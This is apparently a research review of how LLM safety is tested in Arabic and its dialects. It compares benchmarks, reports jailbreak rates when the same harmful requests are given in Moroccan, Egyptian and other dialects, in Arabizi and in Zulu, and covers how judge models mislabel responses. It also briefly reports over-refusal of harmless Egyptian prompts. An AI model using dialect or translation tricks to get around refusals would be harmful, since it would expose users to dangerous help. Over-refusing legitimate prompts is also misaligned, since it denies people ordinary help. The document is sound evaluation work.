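Moroccan Arabic's official status also matters little for safety testing. Whether a model refuses the passport request in Moroccan Arabic depends on the text and refusals in its training data, which that status doesn't change. Testers do need to record which variety a prompt is in, though even native speakers can find it hard to tell.

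### Sentences that belong to several dialects

Keleg and colleagues measured how much the written dialects overlap, using 978 dialect tweets from 14 Arab countries. Three people from each of 11 countries read every tweet and said whether someone from their country could have written it. The researchers took the majority answer for each country and grouped the countries into five regions: the Maghreb, the Nile Basin, the Levant, the Gulf, and the Gulf of Aden (represented only by Yemen).

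More than half of the tweets (544, or 56%) were valid in at least two regions, and 116 were valid in all five. Only 11 were valid only in Yemen, which led the researchers to question whether the Gulf of Aden is a separate dialect region. The Maghreb was the most distinct region, since most of the tweets valid in exactly four regions were invalid only there. Moroccan is therefore easier to tell apart in writing than most dialects, though it shares many sentences with other regions.

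Even among tweets of 16 to 25 words or other tokens, many were valid in several countries. A sentence's distance from Standard Arabic predicted the number of countries where it was valid better than its length did. Annotators rated this distance on four levels, from Standard to informal or vulgar dialect, and the average rating correlated at −0.52 with the number of countries, compared with −0.28 for length. Speech would probably overlap less, because Arabic spelling doesn't show many differences in pronunciation.

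Most programs that identify Arabic dialects give each sentence a single label. *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (2023) argues that these labels are incomplete and make evaluations of the programs unfair. In 66% of one program's apparent errors, both its answer and the official label were valid.

Sentences can also mix dialect with Standard Arabic, and machine translation can produce such mixtures by accident. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to translate 100 medical dialogues from Standard Arabic into Emirati, Jordanian, Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic, and people then corrected the results. The Moroccan translations needed the most correction because the model often wrote mostly Standard Arabic with a few Moroccan words. A safety test that used such translations uncorrected would probably underestimate any difference in refusal between Moroccan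 and Standard Arabic, because its "Moroccan" prompts would be close to Standard Arabic.

### What seven safety tests mean by "Arabic"

Two of the tests, XSafety and MultiJail, each cover Arabic as one of ten languages. XSafety comes from *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023). Three others are entirely in Arabic: AraSafe (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025), ASAS (*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, 2025), and the dataset in *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (Ashraf, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Abdelnasser and colleagues describe the remaining two, RTP-LX and LinguaSafe, which are multilingual.

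| Test | Arabic prompts | How people or programs produced them | Variety | Dialect label on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | 2,800 | Google Translate, then professional correction | Standard | No |
| MultiJail | 315 | Native speakers translated them from English | "Arabic (ar)" | No |
| Ashraf and colleagues | 5,799 | Translation from Chinese through English, plus new regional questions | Probably Standard | No |
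| AraSafe | 12,141 | 110 Arabic speakers wrote them | 84–90% Standard, the rest dialects | Disputed |
| ASAS | 801 | People wrote them | Standard | Not needed |
| RTP-LX | 1,050 | Native speakers adapted 1,000 from English and wrote 50 | Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi | Missing for 1,000 |
| LinguaSafe | 4,030 | Largely machine translation, with a model's revisions and human checks | Not stated | No |

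Translated tests tend to be in Standard Arabic by default. Wang, Tu and colleagues label the Arabic in XSafety only as "Arabic (ar)", and Abdelnasser and colleagues later described it as entirely Standard. Deng and colleagues do not name a variety for MultiJail either. It is probably Standard too, because its translators were native speakers, who would normally write a careful translation in Standard Arabic.

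Published results also use the vague label "Arabic". On XSafety, ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 9.2% of Arabic prompts, compared with 1.0% of English prompts. The 9.2% figure is for Standard Arabic, and ChatGPT could have done much better or worse with the same prompts in Moroccan Arabic.

Ashraf and colleagues took more care than most to make their questions local. They replaced the Chinese details in a set of Chinese questions with Arab ones, so a request for confidential files from Tencent became one for files from Almarai, a Saudi dairy company, and a question about the Nanjing Massacre became one about the deaths at Port Said stadium in Egypt. A native speaker also drafted over 1,000 new questions about the region's politics, history and society, and the team wrote an indirect and a harmless version of each. But the sample questions in the paper are in Standard Arabic, even one about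 Upper Egypt, where people normally speak a quite different variety of Arabic. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset may not fully capture differences between dialects, and suggest building separate sets for particular countries or dialects.

Later papers describe this dataset slightly differently. Mubarak and colleagues and *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) list it as Standard Arabic. Abdelnasser and colleagues say it has one part for Egypt and another for Arabic speakers in general, with no record of each prompt's dialect. These descriptions are compatible if the Egyptian part is about Egypt but written in Standard Arabic.

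ASAS explicitly states that all its prompts are in Standard Arabic and that similar tests in dialects are planned. Of the seven tests, only RTP-LX was designed to use dialects throughout, but most of its prompts are unfinished sentences for a model to continue. These show whether a model will produce toxic language, not whether it refuses a harmful request.

### Does AraSafe have dialect labels?

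AraSafe should be the best of these tests for studying natural dialect, because its makers told participants to use Standard Arabic, their own dialect and, where appropriate, English. Two papers from 2026 give conflicting accounts of whether its prompts have dialect labels. Abdelnasser and colleagues say the prompts are in a range of varieties but are unlabelled, while Zaghouani and colleagues say AraSafe has five automatically detected groups: Standard, Gulf, Levantine, North African and Nile Valley.

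The original AraSafe paper partly supports both. Mubarak and colleagues estimated the mix of dialects in the prompts with a dialect identification program called ASAD, which classified 84% as Standard Arabic and divided the remaining 16% among the four regional groups. They also checked 500 random prompts by hand and found that about 90% were Standard. They do not describe any human labelling of dialects beyond that sample.

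The automatic labels also don't match the participants' home countries well. Of the 110 participants, 82 came from Egypt or Sudan, but the program put only 305 prompts in the Nile Valley group. It put 582 in the Gulf group, although only one participant was from Saudi Arabia and none were from the smaller Gulf states. It labeled 454 as North African, although only two participants, an Algerian and a Tunisian, clearly belonged to that group. Egyptians may have preferred to write in Standard Arabic, and some participants may have written far more prompts than others. If neither explains the mismatch, the program must have put many prompts in the wrong group.

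Even with perfect labels, AraSafe would provide little evidence about individual dialects. If dialect is as common among its roughly 1,250 harmful prompts as in the whole dataset, 125 to 200 of them are in dialect, spread over four regions. AraSafe also had no Moroccan participants.

*ArabicDialectSafety* avoids this problem because native speakers wrote its 24,051 prompts in Standard Arabic or one of five dialects, and labelled the dialect as they wrote. Agreement between annotators on the dialect was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is compatible with the overlap that Keleg and colleagues found, because a Syrian can correctly label a sentence as Syrian even if a Jordanian could have written the same one.

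None of the seven tests in the table pairs a request in Standard Arabic with the same request in a dialect. If a model refuses fewer of the dialect prompts in AraSafe, the dialect might be the cause, or people might have asked about different things in dialect.

### High, medium and low resource

Researchers also disagree about how well resourced Arabic is. Yong and colleagues label Standard Arabic "ar" and call it high-resource. Deng and colleagues put Arabic in the middle group, as does *Soteria* (2025), which presents a method for making models safer in many languages. Mubarak and colleagues write of "a low-resource language like Arabic", and Ashraf and colleagues and the ASAS paper describe it similarly.

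The confusion has led at least two papers to misapply a figure to Arabic. In a 2023 study, Yong and colleagues got harmful answers 79% of the time for four other languages combined, and under 4% of the time for Standard Arabic. Ashraf and colleagues cite the 79% as the rate for translation into lower-resource languages like Arabic, and the ASAS paper cites it as the share of harmful Arabic content that models fail to detect.

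Deng and colleagues explicitly group languages by their share of Common Crawl. Languages with more than 1% are high-resource, those with 0.1% to 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. This rule counts all Arabic text together, so it puts "Arabic" in a single group.

The same rule would usually put a dialect in a lower group. Arabic as a whole makes up at most 1% of the archive, so a dialect would need at least a tenth of all Arabic text to reach 0.1%, and very few of the 27 varieties other than Standard Arabic could. *ReSeTOX* lists seven dialects by code, including Egyptian and Moroccan, and marks all seven "Low", which evidently refers to their resource level.

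It is therefore misleading to use a result for Standard Arabic as evidence about medium-resource languages and then apply the conclusion to people who type in Moroccan Arabic. Training on Standard Arabic may help a model with Moroccan Arabic, but only a direct test can show how much it helps with refusal.

### How well models understand the dialects

Several tests of ability suggest that Standard Arabic helps only partly with the dialects. The most direct is *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2026), based on a widely used multiple-choice exam. Translators adapted about 3,000 questions from 32 academic and professional fields by hand into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. The test also has English and Standard Arabic versions. Since the questions are the same, a difference in scores should mostly reflect the language.

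Altakrori and colleagues found substantial differences between dialects in 19 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Arabic safety research, including the work by Zbib and colleagues, typically uses models of this size, but the gaps could be smaller in the much larger commercial models that most people use.

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) found a similar gap in a test of cultural knowledge, in which models answer multiple-choice questions about dialogues. Every model, including those built mainly for Arabic, did better when the dialogue was in Standard Arabic, even though people normally discuss everyday culture in dialect.

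Machine translation scores show how much the dialects differ from one another. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English by the unmodified system in *ReSeTOX*. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a translation shares more wording with a human one.

| Dialect | Code at the time | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Najdi (central Saudi Arabia) | ars | 19.6 |
| South Levantine | ajp | 16.1 |
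| North Levantine | apc | 13.2 |
| Mesopotamian (Iraq) | acm | 12.6 |
| Egyptian | arz | 12.1 |
| Moroccan | ary | 8.1 |
| Tunisian | aeb | 7.6 |

The two Maghreb dialects have the lowest scores, which agrees with the evidence that they are the most distinct in writing. Spelling may explain part of the difference, because dialects have no standard spelling and BLEU penalises a correct word if the human translator spelled it differently.

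Moroccan was also the hardest dialect for a model that Zaghouani and colleagues trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.96 in Standard Arabic and Syrian but 0.85 in Moroccan. When the model had to name the type of harm, it scored 0.91 in the first two and 0.69 in Moroccan. The researchers suggest that Moroccan vocabulary is more distinctive and that the model had seen less Moroccan text. The dataset has about 2,400 prompts in Moroccan, compared with 5,200 in Syrian and 11,600 in Standard Arabic.

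The model's high scores in Egyptian, Palestinian and Algerian are less informative. All the harmless examples in these dialects come from a single category, adult content, while the harmful ones cover many topics. In Palestinian and Algerian, none of the harmful examples are in that category, so a model could do well just by recognising the topic.

Weaker understanding does not reveal which way refusal will change, as the results for Lao and Hausa showed.

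### Other macrolanguages

Like Arabic, several other languages in the studies of jailbreak rates are macrolanguages. ISO 639-3 lists 25 individual languages under Hmong, 19 under Chinese, 5 under Guaraní and 2 under Swahili. The rates Yong and colleagues report for Hmong and Guaraní apply to whichever variety Google Translate produces. *The Language Barrier* includes Halh Mongolian among its low-resource languages, a more precise name than Mongolian, which is a macrolanguage with two members.

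Chinese is the closest parallel to Arabic. Mandarin and Cantonese speakers cannot understand each other's speech, but they share a written standard based on Mandarin, and safety tests in "Chinese" normally use that standard. Many people in Hong Kong also write informally in Cantonese (yue), which has its own words and characters. A good refusal rate on a "Chinese" test may not hold for prompts in written Cantonese, just as a good rate on an "Arabic" test may not hold for prompts in Moroccan Arabic.

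## How refusal changes between Standard Arabic and its dialects

Some models give harmful answers more often in dialect than in Standard Arabic, and others less often. To measure the effect of dialect, a test has to use the same requests in every variety, because differences in refusal may otherwise come from the topics of the requests. Even within Standard Arabic, the Arabic-centric model ALLaM 2 gives harmful answers to 22.9% of requests involving intellectual property but only 1.8% of those about sex-related crimes. A test with more intellectual property requests in Moroccan than in Egyptian would make Moroccan look riskier even if the dialect had no effect.

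Many tests of Arabic models don't use paired prompts. For example, *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a new family of Arabic-centric models, reports strong refusal on the harmful prompts in AraSafe, which are not paired.

### The same request in six varieties

Abdelnasser and colleagues built *SalamahBench* to make this comparison. It has 8,270 harmful prompts, each in Standard Arabic and the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan dialects, for a total of 49,620. The team took most of them from nine existing datasets, including AraSafe, XSafety and HarmBench, and added 100 about defamation. Some prompts are plain requests and others have an adversarial framing, so the jailbreak rates cover both.

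The team first put all the prompts into Standard Arabic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 then classified each one as harmful or harmless. People resolved cases where the two models' labels differed, removed harmless prompts and checked the categories. Two annotators independently reviewed a sample of 500 prompts and agreed on whether a prompt was harmful in 94.4% of cases.

Gemini 3.5 Flash then translated each Standard Arabic prompt into the five dialects and revised its own drafts. It initially refused 157 of the translations. The team obtained all but two of these by retrying or switching to another model, because dropping the refused prompts would have made the test milder.

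Some source prompts, such as those from RTP-LX, were already in dialect. The team converted these to Standard Arabic, and Gemini translated them back into dialect, so all the dialect text in the test is machine-translated.

Abdelnasser and colleagues tested the multilingual model Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) and three Arabic-centric models, ALLaM 2 (7 billion), Fanar 2 (27 billion) and Karnak 1 (41 billion). Their main judge was Qwen3Guard, which agreed with human safety labels on 84.7% of a checked sample. It labels responses safe, controversial or unsafe, and the researchers counted controversial responses as harmful in their main results.

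### Dialect shift

For each model and variety, the team calculates the jailbreak rate in each of 11 categories of harm and takes the average. The dialect shift is the difference between two of these averages:

dialect shift = (average rate in the dialect) − (average rate in Standard Arabic)

A positive shift means the model gives more harmful answers in the dialect. The average weights every category equally, so the 166 intellectual property prompts count as much as the 1,046 hate prompts. It also leaves out 3,503 prompts, 42% of the test, that belong to none of the 11 categories.

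The table shows the average rate in Standard Arabic and the shift in each dialect, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Variety | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic (rate) | 7.4% | 11.4% | 21.5% |
| Saudi | −1.3 ± 1.1 | +1.5 ± 1.4 | +2.6 ± 1.5 |
| Moroccan | +0.9 ± 1.2 | +1.1 ± 1.5 | +4.4 ± 1.7 |
| Syrian | −0.8 ± 1.2 | +1.3 ± 1.4 | +4.2 ± 1.6 |
| Lebanese | −1.0 ± 1.1 | +2.2 ± 1.4 | +5.1 ± 1.6 |
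| Egyptian | −1.6 ± 1.1 | +1.5 ± 1.4 | +3.3 ± 1.5 |
| Average of the five dialects | −0.8 ± 0.9 | +1.5 ± 1.1 | +3.9 ± 1.2 |

Karnak was less safe in all five dialects, and Fanar was slightly less safe on average. ALLaM's average shift was not distinguishable from zero, but its lower rates in Saudi and Egyptian Arabic were still significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

No dialect was the riskiest for all three models. Moroccan had the highest rate in ALLaM but the smallest increase in Fanar, even though tests of ability and overlap suggest it is one of the dialects furthest from Standard Arabic. The shifts for Syrian and Lebanese, which share an ISO code, were within one point of each other in every model.

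The rate varied much more between models than between dialects. Abdelnasser and colleagues tested three more models in Standard Arabic only. Across all seven models, the average rate ranged from 1.3% for Qwen 3.8 to 26.1% for Jais 2, while changing the dialect shifted the rate by at most 5.1 points.

ALLaM's rate may be lower in Egyptian just because the model refuses more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. *SalamahBench* can't test this because it has no harmless prompts, but Zbib and colleagues found that an earlier ALLaM model refused almost three times as many harmless prompts in Egyptian as in Standard Arabic.

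The models also rarely wrote in dialect. Annotators checked 1,440 responses, an equal number for each of the six prompt varieties, and found that 1,418 (98%) were in Standard Arabic. The shifts therefore mostly reflect how models respond after reading dialect. A model that writes in dialect could have other weaknesses, which this test would miss.

### Absolute and relative change in Qwen 3.8

Qwen 3.8 gave harmful answers to 1.4% of all 8,270 prompts in Standard Arabic. The rate was 2.5% in Saudi and Egyptian, 2.7% in Lebanese, 2.8% in Syrian and 3.6% in Moroccan. Harmful answers were more than two and a half times as common in Moroccan as in Standard Arabic, although the difference was only 2.2 percentage points.

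Qwen can be compared with the other models only by its average rate over the 11 categories, which was 1.3% in Standard Arabic and between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. Its largest increase was 4.6 points, almost as big as Karnak's 5.1, but this brought Qwen's rate to about 4.5 times its Standard Arabic level, while Karnak's rose to only 1.2 times.

The absolute change is more useful for estimating harm. For every 1,000 requests spread evenly over the categories, an increase of 4.6 percentage points means 46 more harmful answers, whatever the starting rate. The relative change shows how much of a model's safety in Standard Arabic is lost in dialect. Qwen had the largest relative increase, but its highest average rate of harmful answers in any dialect (5.9%) was below ALLaM's in Standard Arabic (7.4%).

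Qwen's jailbreak rate for intellectual property rose from 3.0% in Standard Arabic to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects, enough to account for more than half of its average shift. This category matters less if every prompt counts equally. Qwen gave about 180 more harmful answers in Moroccan Arabic than in Standard Arabic, and at most 50 of these can come from intellectual property.

### Categories that move in opposite directions

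To find categories that depart from a model's overall trend, Abdelnasser and colleagues define the category-specific dialect deviation:

deviation = (category's rate in the dialect − category's rate in Standard Arabic) − dialect shift

In the Saudi dialect, for example, ALLaM's dialect shift is −1.3 points. Its rate for intellectual property rose by 12.0 points, a deviation of +13.3 from that shift. Its rate for weapons that kill indiscriminately, such as chemical and biological ones, fell by 9.1 points, a deviation of −7.8.

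The table shows the jailbreak rates for these two categories.

| Model and category | Standard | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2, weapons | 19.5% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 12.1% | 13.0% | 7.4% |
| ALLaM 2, intellectual property | 22.9% | 34.9% | 40.4% | 30.7% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| Fanar 2, weapons | 13.0% | 10.4% | 14.7% | 13.0% | 13.4% | 14.3% |
| Fanar 2, intellectual property | 30.1% | 42.2% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 40.4% | 30.7% |
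| Karnak 1, weapons | 42.9% | 50.2% | 51.5% | 55.0% | 59.3% | 50.6% |
| Karnak 1, intellectual property | 62.7% | 63.9% | 62.7% | 59.6% | 63.3% | 61.4% |

ALLaM became safer on weapons and less safe on intellectual property in every dialect, and the two changes largely cancel out in the average. Without the weapons prompts, its average shift would be about zero instead of −0.8. Without the intellectual property prompts, its Moroccan shift would be about −0.8 instead of +0.9. Whether ALLaM is safer in dialect therefore depends on whether the concern is chemical weapons or intellectual property.

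Karnak gave unsafe responses to requests about weapons more often in dialect than in Standard Arabic, while its rate for intellectual property stayed at around 60%. Helping with a weapon is usually far more serious than reproducing the text of a copyrighted book, so Karnak's change is more worrying than its average shift suggests.

The deviations are easy to misread without the rates. The 11 deviations for a model and dialect add up to zero, so some must be negative unless every category changes by the same amount. Karnak's rate for hate barely changed, from 7.2% in Standard Arabic to between 6.7% and 8.4% in the dialects. Its deviations for hate are still between −2.1 and −4.4 points because the other categories got worse on average.

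Some apparent changes also depend on very few prompts. ALLaM's rate for suicide and self-harm doubled in Syrian Arabic, from 3.6% to 7.3%, but the difference is only four prompts. ALLaM's increase for intellectual property prompts is better supported, averaging 9.8 points across the dialects, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 15.5.

Because the prompts are paired, the team could also count how many individual outcomes changed. Karnak's rate for sexual content was 24.1% in both Standard Arabic and Lebanese, even though 90 prompts got a harmful answer only in Standard Arabic and another 90 only in Lebanese.

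### How good are the dialect translations?

A paired test can still mislead if the translation softens or garbles the request.

Native speakers checked 120 of the Egyptian translations, ten from each of the 11 categories and ten from the remaining prompts. On a 5-point scale, their scores averaged 4.99 for preserving the meaning, 4.98 for preserving the harmful intent and 4.97 for grammar. Scores were lower for natural phrasing (4.73) and for being Egyptian rather than Standard Arabic with a few words changed (4.59). Gemini, then, seldom softened the requests when translating them into Egyptian, but its wording was sometimes too close to Standard Arabic.

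The translations in the other four dialects have had no such check, although the team is working on one. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded a sample from all five dialects and gave the chosen method 98.6 out of 100 for naturalness. This is weaker evidence because one Gemini model was grading another.

Translations into the other dialects may well be worse than those into Egyptian, as the Moroccan ones were when GPT-5.2 translated the dialogues in *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap*. If Gemini's Moroccan was also mostly Standard Arabic, the test would underestimate the effect of that dialect. The Moroccan prompts cannot all have been mostly Standard Arabic, because Qwen's rate was highest in Moroccan. The size of this problem in *SalamahBench* is unknown, because medical dialogues are a different kind of text and Gemini revised its drafts.

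The small shifts are the least reliable. Translation errors that changed the outcome of 2% of prompts would have a larger effect than Fanar's average shift of 1.5 points. Explaining Karnak's 16.5-point increase for weapons in Lebanese would require errors in many more prompts. The increase for intellectual property is harder to judge because all four models received the same translations. If Gemini tended to make copyright requests sound more innocent in dialect, that could have led several models to comply more often.

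Outside researchers cannot simply download the prompts and check, since the team releases them only on request.

### Prompts written by Arabic speakers

For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani and colleagues had regional teams of annotators write the prompts instead of translating them. The teams spent six weeks writing harmful requests and harmless questions on related topics. They were told to write as a real person might, without exaggerated scenarios or the names of real people. The Syrian team also wrote the Palestinian and Standard Arabic prompts, so the Palestinian ones may be less authentic than the rest.

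These prompts are probably closer to what people type, but they are not paired across varieties. The team tried to keep the same intent where possible, but the topics still differ widely. For example, about a third of the Standard Arabic prompts concern adult content, while none of the Moroccan ones do.

The team sent 500 harmful prompts to seven chat models, with GPT-5.2 as a judge that tended to miss harmful answers. These were plain requests. The jailbreak rates were:

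| Model | Harmful answers | Jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1.6% |
| Fanar 2 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 1 | 0.2% |

The paper describes the prompts as dialectal, but the sample comes from a test set in which nearly half the prompts are in Standard Arabic, and the paper does not report results for each variety. Separate results would not help much. If the sample has the same mix as the test set, it contains about 50 Moroccan prompts, so a single harmful answer would change the Moroccan rate by two percentage points, more than most of the shifts in ALLaM and Fanar.

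Fanar 2 had a jailbreak rate of 1.0% on this test and 9.2% across all prompts and varieties in *SalamahBench*. The tests use different prompts and judges, which affects Fanar's rate far more than switching between Standard Arabic and dialect does. A low rate on one test is therefore not evidence that a model is safe in dialect generally.

### Recognising harm in Moroccan

The safety classifier by Zaghouani and colleagues labelled 87% of the Moroccan prompts correctly, compared with at least 96% in every other variety. Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026), in *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, trained another classifier on the same collection of prompts. It was also least accurate in Moroccan, at 93.6%, compared with 97.7% to 99.8% in the other varieties.

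The evidence that types of harm are especially hard to classify in Moroccan Arabic is weaker. The first classifier's F1 score on this task was 0.69 in Moroccan and 0.80 in Algerian, even though its accuracy was 81% in both. The low Moroccan score may be partly an artefact, because F1 is an average over seven categories and the Moroccan data has no examples of one of them, adult content. If that category counted as zero, the average for the other six would be about 0.80.

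Khairallah and Zubiaga's classifier scored 0.88 in both Moroccan and Algerian Arabic, averaged over only the categories present in each dialect. Its lowest score was 0.70, in Standard Arabic. That low score may reflect the prompts more than the variety of Arabic, because their test set had as many prompts in each dialect as the original test set but many more in Standard Arabic.

The mix of training prompts also strongly affected how well this classifier recognised harm. When about 80% of the training prompts were unsafe, it flagged 6,426 of 7,809 test prompts as unsafe, though only 3,851 were. Adding about 7,600 harmless Standard Arabic prompts from AraSafe to the training set reduced the number flagged to 3,888.

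A classifier's poor performance on Moroccan prompts does not show that chat models refuse less in Moroccan, because these classifiers learned from labelled dialect prompts, while a chat model may have learned to refuse mainly in English. In *SalamahBench*, which tests chat models' responses directly, Moroccan was the riskiest dialect for ALLaM and Qwen but not for Fanar or Karnak.

### Compared with Zulu and Arabizi

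The differences between Standard Arabic and the dialects are much smaller than the difference Yong and colleagues found between English and Zulu in 2023. The table compares the main results, but the two rows on refusal are not directly comparable with the others because some non-refusals are harmless.

| Comparison | Measure | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| English to Zulu, GPT-4 (Yong and colleagues) | Jailbreak rate | +52.1 |
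| Standard Arabic to Arabizi, five models (Zbib and colleagues) | Harmful-prompt refusal | −10.5 to −63.3 |
| Standard Arabic to Egyptian, same five models (Zbib and colleagues) | Harmful-prompt refusal | +0.4 to −14.8 |
| Standard Arabic to five dialects, ALLaM, Fanar and Karnak (Abdelnasser and colleagues) | Average jailbreak rate | −1.6 to +5.1 |
| Standard Arabic to five dialects, Qwen 3.8 (Abdelnasser and colleagues) | Average jailbreak rate | +2.0 to +4.6 |

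The contrast with Zulu comes partly from the model's age, since most newer commercial models comply with fewer than 10% of plain Zulu requests. It probably also comes from differences between the languages. Dialect prompts share a script and many words with Standard Arabic, so a model that has learned Standard Arabic can apply that training to them, and it can answer in Standard Arabic. A model trained mainly on English can apply much less of its training to Zulu.

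Within Arabic, script seems to matter more than dialect. All five models that Zbib and colleagues tested refused fewer harmful prompts in Arabizi than in Egyptian. The gap was about three points for Llama and 25 to 49 points for the other four. *SalamahBench* has no Arabizi, so its small shifts apply only to people who type their dialect in Arabic letters.

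## Errors in judging responses, and how large they are beside the dialect gap

In *SalamahBench*, switching from Standard Arabic to a dialect changed a model's average jailbreak rate by at most about five percentage points. These rates rely on labels from a judge model, which makes mistakes. If the judge makes more mistakes on responses to dialect prompts than on responses to Standard Arabic ones, part of the measured gap comes from the judge.

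### Four outcomes

A model asked in Moroccan Arabic how to forge a passport can respond in four ways. It can refuse, give a harmless answer (such as how to replace a lost passport), give a confused answer that misses the point or makes no sense, or explain the forgery in usable detail. Only the last helps a forger, but judges differ in how they classify the other three.

Confused answers cause the most trouble, because studies label them differently. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judge to label both refusals and incoherent answers safe. Yong and colleagues labelled nonsense as unclear, but if the model replied that it did not understand the language, they counted that as a refusal. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint test by several governments' AI safety institutes, requires an acceptable response to be relevant as well as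 safe, so a confused answer could count against the model. *Minionese* counts a fluent answer that misses the point as a successful attack. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, avoids some of this problem by giving refusals and ambiguous responses separate labels.

In the joint test, models answering in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili sometimes combined two outcomes in one response, giving a warning followed by partial harmful instructions. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite, so a program that searches for standard refusal phrases could miss them.

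### Are the harmful answers useful?

An answer can sound harmful without helping anyone do harm. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, repeated one of the successful attacks that Yong and colleagues had published, which asked GPT-4 in Scottish Gaelic for instructions to build an explosive. The original paper printed only the beginning of GPT-4's answer. Souly and colleagues generated three full answers, which began much like the published one but then only told the reader to gather materials, assemble them and test the result. None contained useful information about explosives.

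This one request cannot show how many of the other harmful answers in Scottish Gaelic were equally empty. Some of the vagueness may also come from translating the answers back into English with Google Translate. But the original labelling rules would count many vague answers as harmful, because an on-topic response only had to encourage the harmful aim or suggest one relevant action.

Souly and colleagues propose a score that also measures usefulness:

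score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A judge model sets "refused" to 1 or 0 and rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. The formula rescales these two ratings to run from 0 to 1. A vague answer rated 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing gets 0.25 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.375, while a simple count of non-refusals would score it as 1.

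The team compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a program that looked for refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 higher than people did. The team's new scoring method and the HarmBench classifier were each only 0.01 too high on average. Counting every non-refusal as a jailbreak can therefore greatly exaggerate how much useful help a model gives.

To find out why so many answers were poor, Souly and colleagues tried 37 ways of presenting harmful requests, including translation into Zulu, Hmong, Guaraní and Scottish Gaelic. They used Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that differences in answers would reflect ability. The methods that best avoided refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. This trend is across all 37 methods, most of which are not translations.

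Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, checked usefulness with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse maths and biology questions, then used eight jailbreak methods, one of which was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

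Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answers. If a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly and gets 45% right after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. The tax was small for a method that shows the model many examples of compliant answers, but reached 92% for one that has another model rewrite the prompt. So getting past a refusal does not always make the answer worse. With translation, the loss should depend largely on how well the model handles the language, so GPT-4's empty answers in Scottish Gaelic are weak evidence about newer models.

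### How a judge's errors change the jailbreak rate

A judge can miss harmful responses or flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. Together they determine the reported rate:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful and the judge has a specificity of 98%. If the judge's sensitivity is 89%, it flags 8.9% of all responses correctly and 1.8% wrongly, so the observed rate is 10.7%. If its sensitivity is 70%, the observed rate is 8.8%. This difference of 1.9 points comes entirely from the judge, and it is larger than Fanar's average dialect shift of 1.5 points.

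Specificity matters even more when few responses are harmful. In the first case, lowering it from 98% to 96% raises the observed rate to 12.5%, so a two-point change in specificity has almost as much effect as a 19-point change in sensitivity.

These errors do not create a gap by themselves if they are equally common in both varieties. The formula then simplifies to

observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

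With a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 98%, the judge shrinks every gap to 87% of its true size, so an observed shift of 1.5 points would mean a true shift of about 1.7. The judge can produce a gap where there is none only if its accuracy differs between varieties.

### Three judges on the same responses

Abdelnasser and colleagues compared Qwen3Guard with two other safety classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard. Two experts labelled 1,440 responses, 480 each from ALLaM, Fanar and Karnak, and a third person settled their disagreements. They judged 610 responses harmful. The table shows how well each judge did on this sample and the jailbreak rates it gave the three models over the whole benchmark, with all six varieties combined. The majority vote flags a response if at least two of the three judges do.

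| Judge | Harmful responses found | Accuracy | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, including "controversial" | 89.0% | 84.7% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, "unsafe" only | not reported | not reported | 1.5% | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 23.4% | 65.3% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| PolyGuard | 6.7% | 59.0% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Majority vote | 28.5% | 67.8% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 6.9% |

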